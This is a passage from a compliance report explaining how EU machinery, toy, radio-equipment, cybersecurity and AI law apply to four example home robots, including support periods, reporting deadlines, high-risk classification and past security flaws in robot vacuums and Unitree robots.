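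Selling the frozen model separately changes the result. Part B of Annex I includes protective devices that detect people and logic units that ensure safety functions, and software can count as a safety component under the regulation. A supplier may assess a Part B product without a notified body only if it follows harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, whether or not the model learns. Part B has no equivalent of point 6 for systems that a robot maker develops and embeds itself.

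*EU type-examination* is the practical route through a notified body for a company making 2,000 identical robots a year. The body studies the technical file, examines a sample robot and issues a certificate valid for up to five years. The maker then checks that production matches the sample. The alternatives are an audited quality system, which is a lot of work for a company of 15, or examination of every unit. The maker must report any change to the approved type that may affect its conformity and get additional approval for it, which makes it hard to update the robot's AI model every month, as its developers want to.

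The conventional controller is the best choice for the home helper because it avoids the need for a notified body and keeps working when the Wi-Fi fails. A hosted model could hardly perform a safety function, because every network failure would switch off the protection.

### Standards for service robots and balancing robots

Harmonised standards would make this easier to prove, but few fit a home robot. The closest is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for "personal care robots", which include mobile servant robots like the home helper. The Commission cited the European version under the old Machinery Directive, but that citation gives no presumption of conformity with requirements added in 2023, such as those on self-evolving behaviour. ISO has been working on a revision for service robots generally, but it too would give no presumption until the Commission cited it. Until then, the maker must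 explain in its own file how the robot meets each newer requirement.

EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Machinery Regulation. In the meantime, the July amendment allows manufacturers to use standards cited under the AI Act.

UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, education and entertainment robots. Following it may help with American retailers and product claims. In the EU it counts only as another technical specification that the maker can describe in its file.

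The largest gap in safety standards is for robots that must actively balance, including legged ones. ISO is developing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots of this kind, so even the finished standard won't be written for home use.

Balance needs its own rules because a falling robot can release far more energy than a slow-moving arm carries. If the small humanoid is modelled as a rigid rod, 1.2 m tall and weighing 35 kg, its centre of mass drops 0.6 m when it topples. The fall releases about 206 joules (35 × 9.81 × 0.6), and the top of the head reaches nearly 6 m/s. A thin layer of foam does not make such a fall safe. The home helper's arm, moving at 0.24 m/s, carries about 0.04 joules.

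A humanoid is also hard to stop safely, because it collapses when its power is cut, whereas cutting the power to an industrial arm usually makes it safe. Under Annex III, an emergency stop must not create additional risks, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. The maker would need a controlled crouch that the robot can complete even with a nearly empty battery. If the state of the art cannot fully meet a requirement, Annex III requires the design to come as close as possible. A humanoid maker can use this provision, but it would have to show that a lower, lighter or slower robot wasn't a reasonable solution.

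### Technical file, instructions and CE marking

The technical file links every applicable requirement to a protective measure and to the evidence for it. For the gripper, it links the requirement on moving parts to the 30 N motor and the measured forces. The file also holds the drawings, test reports, instructions, production checks, and the declarations for any machinery or other EU-regulated product built into the robot. If sensor data controls safety operations, the maker must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities and limits, and its data, development and testing. A 15-person firm may be unable to get that information about someone else's AI model, which is another reason to keep the model out of the safety functions. Authorities can ask for the source code of the safety software if they need it to check conformity. The maker must keep the file for at least ten years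 after placing the robot on the market.

Instructions can be digital if the owner can download and print them. They must stay online for the robot's expected lifetime, and for at least ten years. A buyer who asks for a paper copy at the time of purchase must get one free within a month. The essential safety information must always come on paper. The instructions must describe foreseeable misuse, the remaining risks, how to free something trapped in the gripper, and the areas where the robot is meant to travel. Sales literature may not contradict the instructions on safety.

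The maker then signs one declaration of conformity covering all the EU laws that require one, including the Radio Equipment Directive. The declaration can come with the robot or be available online through a web address or code printed in the instructions. The robot carries the CE marking, the maker's contact details, the model, any serial number, the year of construction, the power in kilowatts and the mass. If a notified body was involved under point 6, its number follows the CE marking.

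### Whether the January 2027 date still stands

The Machinery Regulation's start date has not moved since the 2023 correction, according to the full list of changes in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 27 July 2026. CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the European farm machinery association and others, asked in January for the cybersecurity requirements to be delayed until 11 December 2027, but the July amendment did not delay them.

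The German accident insurers' federation notes that a single declaration can cite both the old directive and the new regulation if the product meets both. That would suit a manufacturer unsure whether a shipment will reach its EU distributor before or after 20 January.

A separate proposal, Omnibus IV, would make electronic declarations compulsory. Machinery makers would have to comply from January 2027, while other sectors would get 24 months to adapt, as the materials-handling federation FEM complained in *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*. The text was still a proposal when the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) went to delegations on 26 June. According to the legislative tracker BILL, consumers would still get key safety information on paper or on the product. The home helper's maker can avoid the uncertainty by putting its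 declaration online now, which the regulation already allows.

### The floor cleaner and the talking toy

The floor cleaner has a shorter route to compliance. The Radio Equipment Directive's general safety requirement includes the safety objectives of the Low Voltage Directive without its voltage limits, so it covers a 15-volt vacuum. The usual reference is the EN 60335 series for household appliances, in which part 2-2 covers vacuum cleaners. The main physical hazard is probably the lithium battery, so the most important tests are for overcharging, short circuits and overheating. The maker may assess safety itself, without a notified body, even if it uses no harmonised standard. It does need a notified body for the requirement to use the radio spectrum efficiently if it doesn't fully apply the cited standards.

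The talking toy's maker may also assess the toy without a notified body, provided that harmonised standards cover all the toy's safety requirements and the maker applies them in full. The main standards are the EN 71 series, for mechanical, fire and chemical hazards, and EN IEC 62115, for electric toys. Otherwise a notified body must examine a sample. The tests involve dropping the toy, pulling at its eyes and seams, checking whether a child can get at the battery, and measuring the chemicals that come out of the material.

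For units placed on the market from 1 August 2030, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 keeps this division between self-assessment and outside examination. It adds restrictions on substances that disrupt hormones and on PFAS, a family of chemicals that break down very slowly. It also replaces the declaration of conformity with a digital product passport, which buyers and inspectors open through a code on the toy. A company that expects to sell the same toy in 2030 should ask its fabric and plastics suppliers about those substances well before then, since changing a material means repeating the tests.

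## Keeping the robot secure from design to end of support

A home helper is unsafe if a stranger can log in to it, watch through its camera and move its arm, even if it passes every force test. EU cybersecurity rules for radio equipment already apply to all four example robots. The Cyber Resilience Act adds much broader duties from 11 December 2027, including years of security updates, but its duty to report attacks started on 11 September 2026.

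### The radio equipment rules

Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/30 has applied three cybersecurity requirements of the Radio Equipment Directive to connected products. Equipment that can communicate over the internet must not harm the network or misuse its resources, for instance by taking part in attacks on other computers. If it also handles personal data, it must protect the user's privacy. If users can transfer money through it, it must help protect them from fraud. The first two apply to all four robots, and the third would apply to the home helper if its owner could make payments through it. A toy that handles personal data needs the privacy safeguards even if it connects only by Bluetooth and never goes online.

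Each requirement has its own standard, EN 18031-1, -2 and -3. The standards cover measures such as access control, encryption and secure updates. The maker documents which of these the robot needs and how the maker tested them. The Commission cited all three standards in the Official Journal in January 2025 but limited the presumption of conformity. A product that lets its owner go without a password, or a toy whose access controls leave out the parent or guardian, does not get the presumption for that part of the standard. For products that handle money, the standard's criteria for secure updates are not enough by themselves.

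If one of these limits applies, the maker needs a notified body for the requirement concerned. The home helper's maker can avoid this cheaply by requiring the owner to choose a password before the app completes setup. The talking toy's maker can avoid it by linking the toy to a parent's account.

The radio rules apply to the robot as it is when it goes on sale. EN 18031 requires a secure way to install updates but doesn't set a minimum number of years for which the maker must supply them. The radio rules also don't require the maker to report attacks or to answer researchers who find a flaw.

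### Risk assessment and the limits of the product

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers products with digital elements, meaning hardware or software that can connect to a device or network. The maker's own remote services count as part of the product if the robot needs them for any of its functions. If owners can look through the home helper's camera from work, the server that relays the pictures must be as secure as the robot, even if the maker rents it from a cloud company. It is harder to say whether the hosted AI model also counts, because another firm developed it.

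The Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but authorities will probably follow it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the guidance as adopted. But *European Commission guidance on the CRA*, from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, describes it as approved in draft, with formal adoption to follow once all the language versions are ready.

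Readers of the guidance already disagree about whether update servers are part of the product. Orrick lists the infrastructure for distributing security updates among the maker's internal systems, which are not part of the product. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), by the German security consultancy SCHUTZWERK, treats a maker's update service as part of the product. The disagreement makes little difference to the home helper's maker, because a separate requirement obliges it to distribute updates securely.

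As with machinery, the maker starts with a risk assessment. It lists what an attacker could want from the robot (the pictures, the floor plan, the Wi-Fi password, control of the arm) and how the attacker could reach it. It then decides which of the Act's requirements apply and how the robot will meet them. The maker may not use the cost of a fix as a reason to accept a risk. According to SCHUTZWERK, an instruction to use a product only on trusted networks does not replace a login on its control interface. If the maker can't reduce a risk enough, it has to change the design or drop the function.

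### Secure defaults, components and bought-in parts

The Act's product requirements are general, and the risk assessment determines how strictly each one applies. For the home helper they lead to a fairly concrete list:

- The robot has no known exploitable vulnerability when it goes on the market.
- It is secure with its factory settings, and the owner can reset it to them.
- Only authorised people and services can log in, and the robot reports possible unauthorised access.
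- It encrypts pictures, sound and maps, and collects only the data it needs.
- It installs security updates automatically unless the owner turns this off.
- It keeps working at a basic level during an attack on its connection.
- An owner who sells the robot can easily delete all data from it.

The first requirement is hard to meet because it applies to each unit, not to the model. Suppose someone publishes a serious flaw in the robot's operating system while a container of home helpers is on a five-week sea voyage. According to the Act's preamble, each unit should have all available security updates when it is placed on the market, and these robots would not. Having the robot install the update before it does anything else is probably acceptable, since the Act takes account of updates that the user has to install, but the preamble's wording is stricter.

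The maker needs a *software bill of materials*, a machine-readable list of the robot's software components, to know whether a new flaw affects the robot. The list must include at least the top-level dependencies, the components that the maker's own software uses directly. Listing the components inside those dependencies is also sensible, because many serious flaws are in components several layers down. The maker doesn't have to publish the list, but authorities can ask for it.

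A 15-person company writes little of this software itself. The Act requires the company to exercise due diligence when it uses parts made by others, including free open-source software. Suitable checks listed in the preamble include looking for a CE marking, reading the part's update history, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. The CE marking will help little at first, because many parts on sale in 2027 will predate the Act.

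The robot's maker remains responsible for the security of the components it buys, even if it has done due diligence on them. If the Wi-Fi module has a flaw, the home helper's maker must report it to the module's manufacturer, fix it in the robot, and share any fix it wrote itself. If the supplier stops issuing updates after two years, the maker must still deal with later flaws and may be unable to fix them. A company that puts its brand on another factory's robot also has the duties of a manufacturer, and it can't fulfil them without the source code or a firm contract for updates.

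### Protection against corruption under the Machinery Regulation

The home helper's maker must finish part of this work early, because section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation's Annex III requires *protection against corruption* from 20 January 2027. Connecting another device to the robot must not create a dangerous situation, and the maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate changes. Section 1.2.1 requires that attacks on the control system not create a hazard.

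The European Union names both sections in the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble and expects that meeting the Act's requirements could make it easier to comply with those sections. The maker still has to show the connection in its file and follow each law's assessment procedure. For example, installing only software that carries the maker's digital signature protects the owner's data and prevents an attacker from raising the arm's speed limit. Encrypting the camera pictures does nothing for machine safety. A service port under the battery cover that gives access to the force settings is a problem under both laws.

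The separate safety controller recommended for the home helper also limits the harm an attacker can do. An attacker who takes over the software that chooses tasks could send the robot around the living room, but couldn't make the gripper close with more than 30 N. The EN 18031 standards give no presumption of conformity with the machinery rules, because they address networks, privacy and fraud rather than injury. European standards bodies have been working on a separate standard for machinery, EN 50742.

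### Support period and updates

The *support period* is how long the maker must handle vulnerabilities and supply free security updates. It must last as long as people can reasonably expect to use the product, and at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. If buyers can reasonably expect to use the 900-euro home helper for eight years, its support period is eight years.

The maker may also consider how long rival products get updates and how long its main suppliers support their parts. Neither factor can justify a support period under five years, which is allowed only if the product is expected to be used for less time. Two years would be hard to defend for the talking toy, because even if a six-year-old loses interest by eight, the toy may pass to a younger sibling or a second-hand buyer. The maker must record its reasoning in the technical file, and the Commission can set minimum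 periods for product categories if makers choose periods that are too short.

Every robot needs its full support period, including the last one sold. If the home helper stays on sale from December 2027 to December 2030 and has a five-year support period, the maker needs people who can fix its software until December 2035. One engineer at 60,000 euros a year would cost 480,000 euros over those eight years, or 80 euros for each of the 6,000 robots sold. For the last five years, the maker would have no sales of this model to pay for the work.

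An update must remain available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later. Where technically feasible, the maker must supply security fixes separately from new features, so that owners don't have to accept a redesigned app to get a fix. The maker must also test the robot's security regularly. According to Orrick, new threats may call for new tests, so repeating the same ones is not enough.

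Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. The robot should also notify its owner when support has ended, if technically feasible. Before closing down, a company must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. The preamble suggests that makers consider releasing the source code at the end of support. However, nobody is obliged to take over updates from a bankrupt manufacturer.

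### When an update makes the robot a new product

An update counts as a substantial modification, and so needs a new conformity assessment, if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the intended purpose that the maker assessed. The version number and the amount of changed code don't matter.

Ordinary security fixes and new app languages are generally not substantial modifications. A feature that lets a friend steer the home helper over the internet could well be one, because it gives attackers a new way in. The maker can make new features less likely to count as substantial by including them in the original risk assessment. SCHUTZWERK recommends a short security review before every release to check for changes to the robot's interfaces, data flows and access rights.

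If a substantial modification brings a robot from before 11 December 2027 under the Act, Orrick says the maker does not have to make the whole robot comply.

### Default and important products

Most products are in the default class, and their makers may assess them without a notified body. The Act has stricter assessment routes for *important* products, which it divides into classes I and II, and for *critical* products such as smartcards. The four robots are unlikely to be critical products or to be in class II, which includes firewalls.

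The class depends on the product's core functionality, meaning the main features it needs to serve its purpose. Class I includes general-purpose voice assistants for smart homes and home security products such as cameras and baby monitors. The home helper has a voice interface and a camera, but its core function is to pick things up, so it stays in the default class. So does the floor cleaner, even if it can send pictures of the empty house. Containing a component from a listed category does not put the whole product in that category. For example, a news app that contains a web browser is not classed as a browser (European Union, 2025). Since advertising is evidence of core functionality, the home helper's maker should not market the robot mainly as a moving security camera. A desktop robot that only answers questions and switches the lights on could easily count as a voice assistant.

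The talking toy is in class I, where the Act lists internet-connected toys that have "social interactive features (e.g. speaking or filming)" or can track a child's location. A stranger who gains control of the toy could listen to a six-year-old and talk back. The lawmakers wanted stricter checks where a security flaw could seriously harm people, and they considered children especially vulnerable.

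For a class I product, the maker may do the assessment itself only if it fully applies harmonised standards, common specifications issued by the Commission, or a suitable European certification scheme. Otherwise, a notified body must examine the product type or approve the company's quality system. No harmonised standard for the Act had been cited in the Official Journal by 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). Under a draft timetable from the same month, the standards bodies were to finish the product-specific standards by 31 December 2026, and the Commission must then decide whether to cite them.

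The toy's maker should therefore book a notified body for units placed on the market from 11 December 2027 and not rely on being able to self-assess. The toy could need outside checks under two laws, since toy law has its own conditions for self-assessment. An existing notified body certificate for cybersecurity under the radio rules stays valid until 11 June 2028 unless it expires sooner, but it covers only the risks those rules address.

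Every robot needs a technical file, whatever its class. The file contains the risk assessment, a description of the software and how its parts fit together, the software bill of materials, the test reports, the reasons for the support period, and the procedure for handling vulnerabilities. The maker must keep it up to date during the support period. Small enterprises like the home helper's maker may use a simplified form, which the Commission must provide and notified bodies must accept. Notified bodies must also reduce their fees for smaller firms.

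### The duty to report attacks

Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report *actively exploited vulnerabilities* in their products and *severe incidents*. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. An incident is severe if it threatens the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or its users' networks. For example, an attacker who puts malicious code on the maker's update server has caused a severe incident, even if no robot has installed the code yet.

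Manufacturers don't have to report much of what their security teams deal with. A published flaw in a component isn't reportable until someone exploits it in the manufacturer's own product, and a published attack method is not evidence that anyone has used it. The European Union also excludes flaws found through good-faith testing.

The reports go through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. There are three stages:

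| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Full notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the full notification |

The maker becomes aware of an attack when its first assessment establishes with a reasonable degree of certainty that it occurred. It must carry out that assessment without delay, so it can't postpone the deadline by leaving a complaint unread. The maker should record the time it became aware, because the reporting platform did not do so when it launched, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

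A report goes to one national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), and normally to ENISA at the same time. That CSIRT passes it on to the other countries where the product is on sale. A company with no establishment in the EU reports to the country of its authorised representative. If it has no representative, it reports to the country of its main importer, then that of its main distributor, then the country where it has the most users. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, as of October 2026 the reporting platform is available only in English, and someone from the company needs a personal EU Login account with two-step verification. ENISA advises firms to register on the platform, which takes a few minutes, only when they have something to report. They can create the EU Login account earlier, and a small firm should do so. If the platform is down, the maker waits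 and reports when it is back.

The duty also covers robots already in people's homes, including those sold before the Act existed, and it continues after the support period ends. A maker does not have to report attacks it knew about before 11 September 2026. If it learns today that someone is attacking a robot it sold in 2021, it must report the attack.

Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline, but the exemption does not cover the later reports. The Act's fines don't start until 11 December 2027. The exemption refers to paragraphs 3 to 9 of the article on penalties, whereas the fines for failing to report are in paragraph 2. This appears to be a drafting error, and the intention is clear enough because the exemption explicitly names the 24-hour deadlines. Small firms can also get help from the CSIRTs, and reporting does not by itself increase a maker's liability.

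### A timeline for the home helper

Suppose a customer in Lyon writes to the home helper's maker in February 2027 because the robot's camera moved during the night. The maker's authorised representative is in the Netherlands, so the maker sends its reports to the Dutch CSIRT.

| Time in Shenzhen | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 February, 09:00 | The complaint arrives, and the engineers start checking the server logs. |
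| Wednesday 3 February, 15:00 | They confirm that someone has used a flaw in the login to watch three homes. The deadlines start to run. |
| Thursday 4 February, 15:00 | The early warning is due. It can be brief, but must list the EU countries where the company knows the robot is on sale. |
| Saturday 6 February, 15:00 | The full notification is due, with the nature of the flaw and what owners can do in the meantime. |
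| Friday 12 February | An update that fixes the flaw is ready. |
| Friday 26 February | The final report is due, with the severity of the flaw, any information about the attacker and details of the update. |

Lunar New Year's Day falls on 6 February 2027, when most companies in Shenzhen are closed. Deadlines set in hours run through weekends and holidays, so at least two people need access to the platform and the logs. The deadline shown on the platform can also differ from the legal one. According to ENISA, the platform's 72-hour counter runs for 48 hours from when the company submits the early warning. If the company sends the warning at 18:00 on Wednesday, the platform shows the next report as due at 18:00 on Friday, 21 hours before the legal deadline.

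The company must also tell the affected owners about the flaw and what they can do about it, such as unplugging the robot until the update arrives. Because strangers have seen inside people's homes, it will almost certainly have to notify data protection authorities too, under a separate 72-hour deadline.

### Flaws found in robot vacuums

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke showed that an attacker could take over several Ecovacs robots by Bluetooth from up to about 130 metres away and use their cameras and microphones. Ecovacs first told customers they had little to worry about and later promised fixes. In October 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that strangers had taken control of Ecovacs vacuums in several American cities in May and shouted racist abuse through the loudspeakers. Nobody has published a reliable count of the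 robots involved. Ecovacs blamed passwords the attackers had obtained from other services, and promised a security upgrade for the affected model.

A maker would now have to report attacks like those on American homes if they happened in the EU. Ecovacs would have a weak argument if it called reused passwords the customers' mistake and not a flaw in the product. The Act's preamble gives weaknesses in authentication as an example of an exploited vulnerability, and a robot with a camera should be able to resist an attacker who has only an old password.

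South Korea's consumer agency tested six robot vacuums in 2025 and found that inadequate login checks on models from Narwal, Dreame and Ecovacs could let outsiders see stored photos or switch on the camera. All three brands are well known, so the problem extends beyond obscure makers.

The largest documented exposure came in February 2026. The Verge reported that a hobbyist who wanted to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller had gained access to about 7,000 Romos in 24 countries. He could see live pictures and floor plans of strangers' homes. DJI said it had discovered the problem itself in late January. The company fixed it with updates on 8 and 10 February that needed no action from owners.

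The weakness was in DJI's servers, but the Cyber Resilience Act covers these as well as the vacuums, because a vacuum that sends its pictures through the maker's server depends on that server for one of its functions. From 11 December 2027, the access controls on such a server must meet the same requirements as the robot. The reporting duty would probably not apply, because the hobbyist had no malicious intent. The maker might therefore not have to tell any authority about a weakness that exposed about 7,000 households, unless it found evidence that someone else had used it.

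### Flaws found in Unitree's robots

In March 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published their finding that Unitree's Go1 robot dog automatically connected to a remote-access service that Unitree had not told buyers about. Anyone with the right key could find the connected dogs and access them, including their cameras. The researchers counted 1,919 devices, some of them on university networks. Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the key. It shut the service down and noted that the Go1 had been discontinued.

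For a robot placed on the market from 11 December 2027, an undocumented remote-access service would be hard to reconcile with the requirements to have secure defaults and limit the ways into a product. Those requirements don't apply to the Go1 because it is too old. But if Unitree learned today that hackers had used a key to such a service to reach customers' robots, it would have 24 hours to send an early warning, even though it no longer sells the model.

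The same researchers disclosed a more serious flaw in September 2025, IEEE Spectrum reported. It was in the Bluetooth feature owners use to connect the robot to Wi-Fi, and it affected Unitree's Go2 and B2 dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. Someone nearby could take complete control of a robot, and one compromised robot could infect others within range. The researchers did not say how many robots had the flaw.

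The two researchers said they contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped replying in July. After they published the flaw, Unitree said it had finished most of the fixes and would send them to customers soon. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a maker must publish a procedure for people who report flaws, provide a contact point that is not just a chatbot, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. Four months without a fix would be hard to justify. Here too, the maker would have to report the flaw to ENISA only if a malicious actor had used it.

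In 2025, Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, found that the G1 humanoid sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. No attacker was involved, so the question is whether the robot collects more data than it needs, which the Act will forbid. Data protection law already applies where the data can be linked to a person.

Robots placed on the EU market since August 2025 have also had to meet the radio equipment rules, so an authority could already have asked Unitree how the Bluetooth feature protected owners' data. For units sold before then, the Cyber Resilience Act adds only the reporting duty, and their owners depend on whether Unitree chooses to keep sending updates.

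## When the EU AI Act applies to the robot

The Cyber Resilience Act covers every connected robot, but most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Of the four example robots, the talking toy is the most likely to contain a high-risk system. The home helper's maker can avoid the high-risk duties by keeping AI out of the robot's safety functions. The AI Act's shorter rules on manipulation, disclosure and marking also apply to AI systems that aren't high-risk, and they are already in force.

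### The two conditions

Under Article 6(1) of the Act, AI in a product is high-risk if both of these are true:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or the AI is itself such a product.
2. That product must undergo conformity assessment by a third party, usually a notified body.

Annex I of the AI Act includes the EU laws on machinery, toys and radio equipment. An AI system can itself be the product if a company sells it separately, for example as software that detects people near a robot arm.

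Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts the AI system on the market under its own name. For a robot, this is normally the robot maker. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training and test data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. It must also run a quality management system, monitor the AI after sale and report serious incidents.

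AI can also be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III. The uses relevant to robots include education and employment, according to the lawyers Ahmadi and Haas (2026). A classroom robot that grades pupils would therefore be high-risk even if it could not hurt anyone. The duties for Annex III systems start on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in products.

### What counts as a safety component

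An AI system is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The July 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, narrowed both parts of this definition. A system now fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used only for convenience, automation, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

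That exception reverses much of the narrowing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of AI that saves fuel in a household gas appliance. The AI has no safety purpose, but it is a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. The amendment probably makes more difference where only property is at risk, because the exception mentions health and safety but not property. For example, a convenience feature in the floor cleaner should no longer be a safety component just because its failure could make the robot knock over a vase.

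Under the Commission's draft, the danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, but it can be psychological as well as physical. The draft isn't binding, and it came out in May, before the amendment became law.

### When a product needs third-party assessment

Toy makers can assess their own toys, without a notified body, if they fully apply harmonised standards. The European Commission still treats such a toy as meeting the third-party condition, because the law allows self-assessment only when the maker applies those standards. The preamble to the 2025 toy regulation supports this reading, since it says that the maker's choice of procedure should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke warned that the draft could capture more AI in products than businesses had assumed.

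The amendment confirms that a high-risk component does not by itself oblige the maker to use a notified body. But to assess the product without one, the maker must also apply harmonised standards or Commission specifications that cover all the AI Act's technical requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Unless the rest are published by August 2028, the maker of a high-risk toy will need a notified body.

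The result is different for radio equipment, because the maker may assess its safety itself, even without standards. The amendment also excludes outside checks that concern only risks other than health and safety, such as checks on radio spectrum use. The same wording should exclude notified-body checks under the radio cybersecurity rules, which protect networks, privacy and money.

### Why machinery now has its own route

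The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as toys and radio equipment. For products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the Act leaves the requirements to each product's own legislation. An amendment to the Act moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

The Commission must therefore add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, which are rules it adopts under powers that the European Parliament and the Council have given it. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's high-risk duties, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act's own duties start on the same date for toys and radio equipment. Those duties may be lighter than the current text suggests, because the Commission must decide by 2 August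 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection and limit the AI Act's duties there.

The European Union justified the move in the amendment's preamble by arguing that applying both laws to the same machine could lead to overlaps. The online explainer *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as "relocated", not dropped. Removing the overlaps may save companies only a modest amount, though, because the AI Act already allowed them to include AI risks in their existing risk assessments and quality systems.

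The argument against relying on delegated acts is that machines could end up with weaker rules or none. If the acts are late, the AI Act's requirements do not apply to machines in the meantime. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission has to send them the text by early April 2028, and a small manufacturer would need it much sooner to redesign a robot. Lawmakers chose the date to "avoid a legal gap". The articles that the Commission must carry over also leave out the AI Act's duties on model suppliers to help companies that build high-risk systems.

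Article 2(2) lists the few AI Act provisions that still apply to high-risk AI in machines. The list leaves out the bans on harmful practices and the duty to disclose that a system is AI. Read literally, Article 2(2) could exempt a single model from both rules if it talked to the family and also controlled the robot's safety stop. It is hard to believe that the lawmakers intended this, and a maker would be unwise to rely on it.

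The Machinery Regulation's rules on control systems and machine learning apply to AI-enabled machines from 20 January 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements apply from December 2027. General product safety and liability law applies as well. Until August 2028, however, there are no specific duties on the quality of training data or on monitoring the AI after sale. Toys are also without these duties until the same day, so the delay comes from the postponement, not from the move to Section B. The move creates a gap in protection only if the Commission's rules arrive late or are weaker than the AI Act's.

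### The test applied to the four robots

Suppose a robot uses a trained model to stop its motors when a child's hand comes near. The model is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury. Whether it is high-risk depends on which product law covers the robot.

| Main product law | Does the product need third-party assessment? | Is the model high-risk? | AI requirements from 2 August 2028 |
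|---|---|---|---|
| Toy law | Yes, on the Commission's draft reading | Yes | AI Act, directly |
| Machinery law, and the model keeps learning after sale | Yes | Yes | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts |
| Machinery law, and the model is frozen before sale | Probably not, but the wording is open to dispute | Probably not | None on the narrower reading |
| Radio law only | Not for health and safety | No | None |

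The home helper's language model only chooses tasks, and the separate safety controller limits what a bad instruction can do. The model could still give dangerous advice about cleaning products, which might make it a safety component. Even then, the model would not be high-risk, because a household robot with a conventional controller does not need third-party assessment. If marketing the robot as a playmate made it a toy, this reasoning would no longer apply.

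The floor cleaner is not high-risk, even if it uses AI to recognise a staircase or a sleeping dog, because radio law does not require a third party to assess its safety.

The small humanoid shows that the test may exclude dangerous software. If a neural network keeps the robot upright and fails, 35 kg can fall on someone, so the network is a safety component as the AI Act defines the term. Under the Machinery Regulation, however, learning software needs a notified body only when it ensures a safety function, and walking is probably an ordinary operating function. The network would then not be high-risk, although it is more dangerous than the talking toy's motors. It would be high-risk if it kept learning and also controlled the emergency crouch, which exists to protect people.

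The talking toy is the hardest case. Its language model is meant to entertain, and the Commission's draft treats AI that recommends music in a connected toy as harmless. But an open conversation with a six-year-old is riskier than recommending music, because the model could tell the child how to open the battery compartment or frighten her badly. Language models are known to give such answers. The maker will also want a filter that blocks dangerous answers. If the filter uses AI, it fulfils a safety function, because its purpose is to prevent harm. Leaving the filter out would not help the maker, because a failure of the language model would then be more likely to hurt someone.

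Under the Commission's interpretation, the toy also meets the third-party assessment condition, so its maker should plan for high-risk status. The AI Act would then be the third law, after toy law and the Cyber Resilience Act, that could require a notified body to assess this 90-euro product. High-risk AI that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements and has the necessary declaration also meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so some of the work counts toward both laws. A toy that only plays recorded stories would avoid the high-risk duties.

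### Models already on sale

The AI Act's transition rule is more generous than those of the other laws in this report. For high-risk AI, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. If the toy's maker lawfully sells one unit in the EU before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical toys afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties. A significant change to the design ends this exemption.

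The exemption is less useful for a toy that uses a hosted model, because suppliers retire old models and a replacement that behaves differently could well be a significant change. A maker also cannot count on the exemption for machinery. The exemption suspends duties under the AI Act, but the new AI requirements for machinery will be part of the Machinery Regulation, which applies to each unit when it is placed on the market. The delegated acts may include their own transition period.

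### Bans and emotion recognition

Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban would cover, for example, a toy that kept a child playing by daring her to climb higher on the furniture. It applies even if the maker did not intend the distortion.

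Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI that generates sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a robot maker adds an image generator to its app, the ban applies even if the maker never intended such material, provided that it is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

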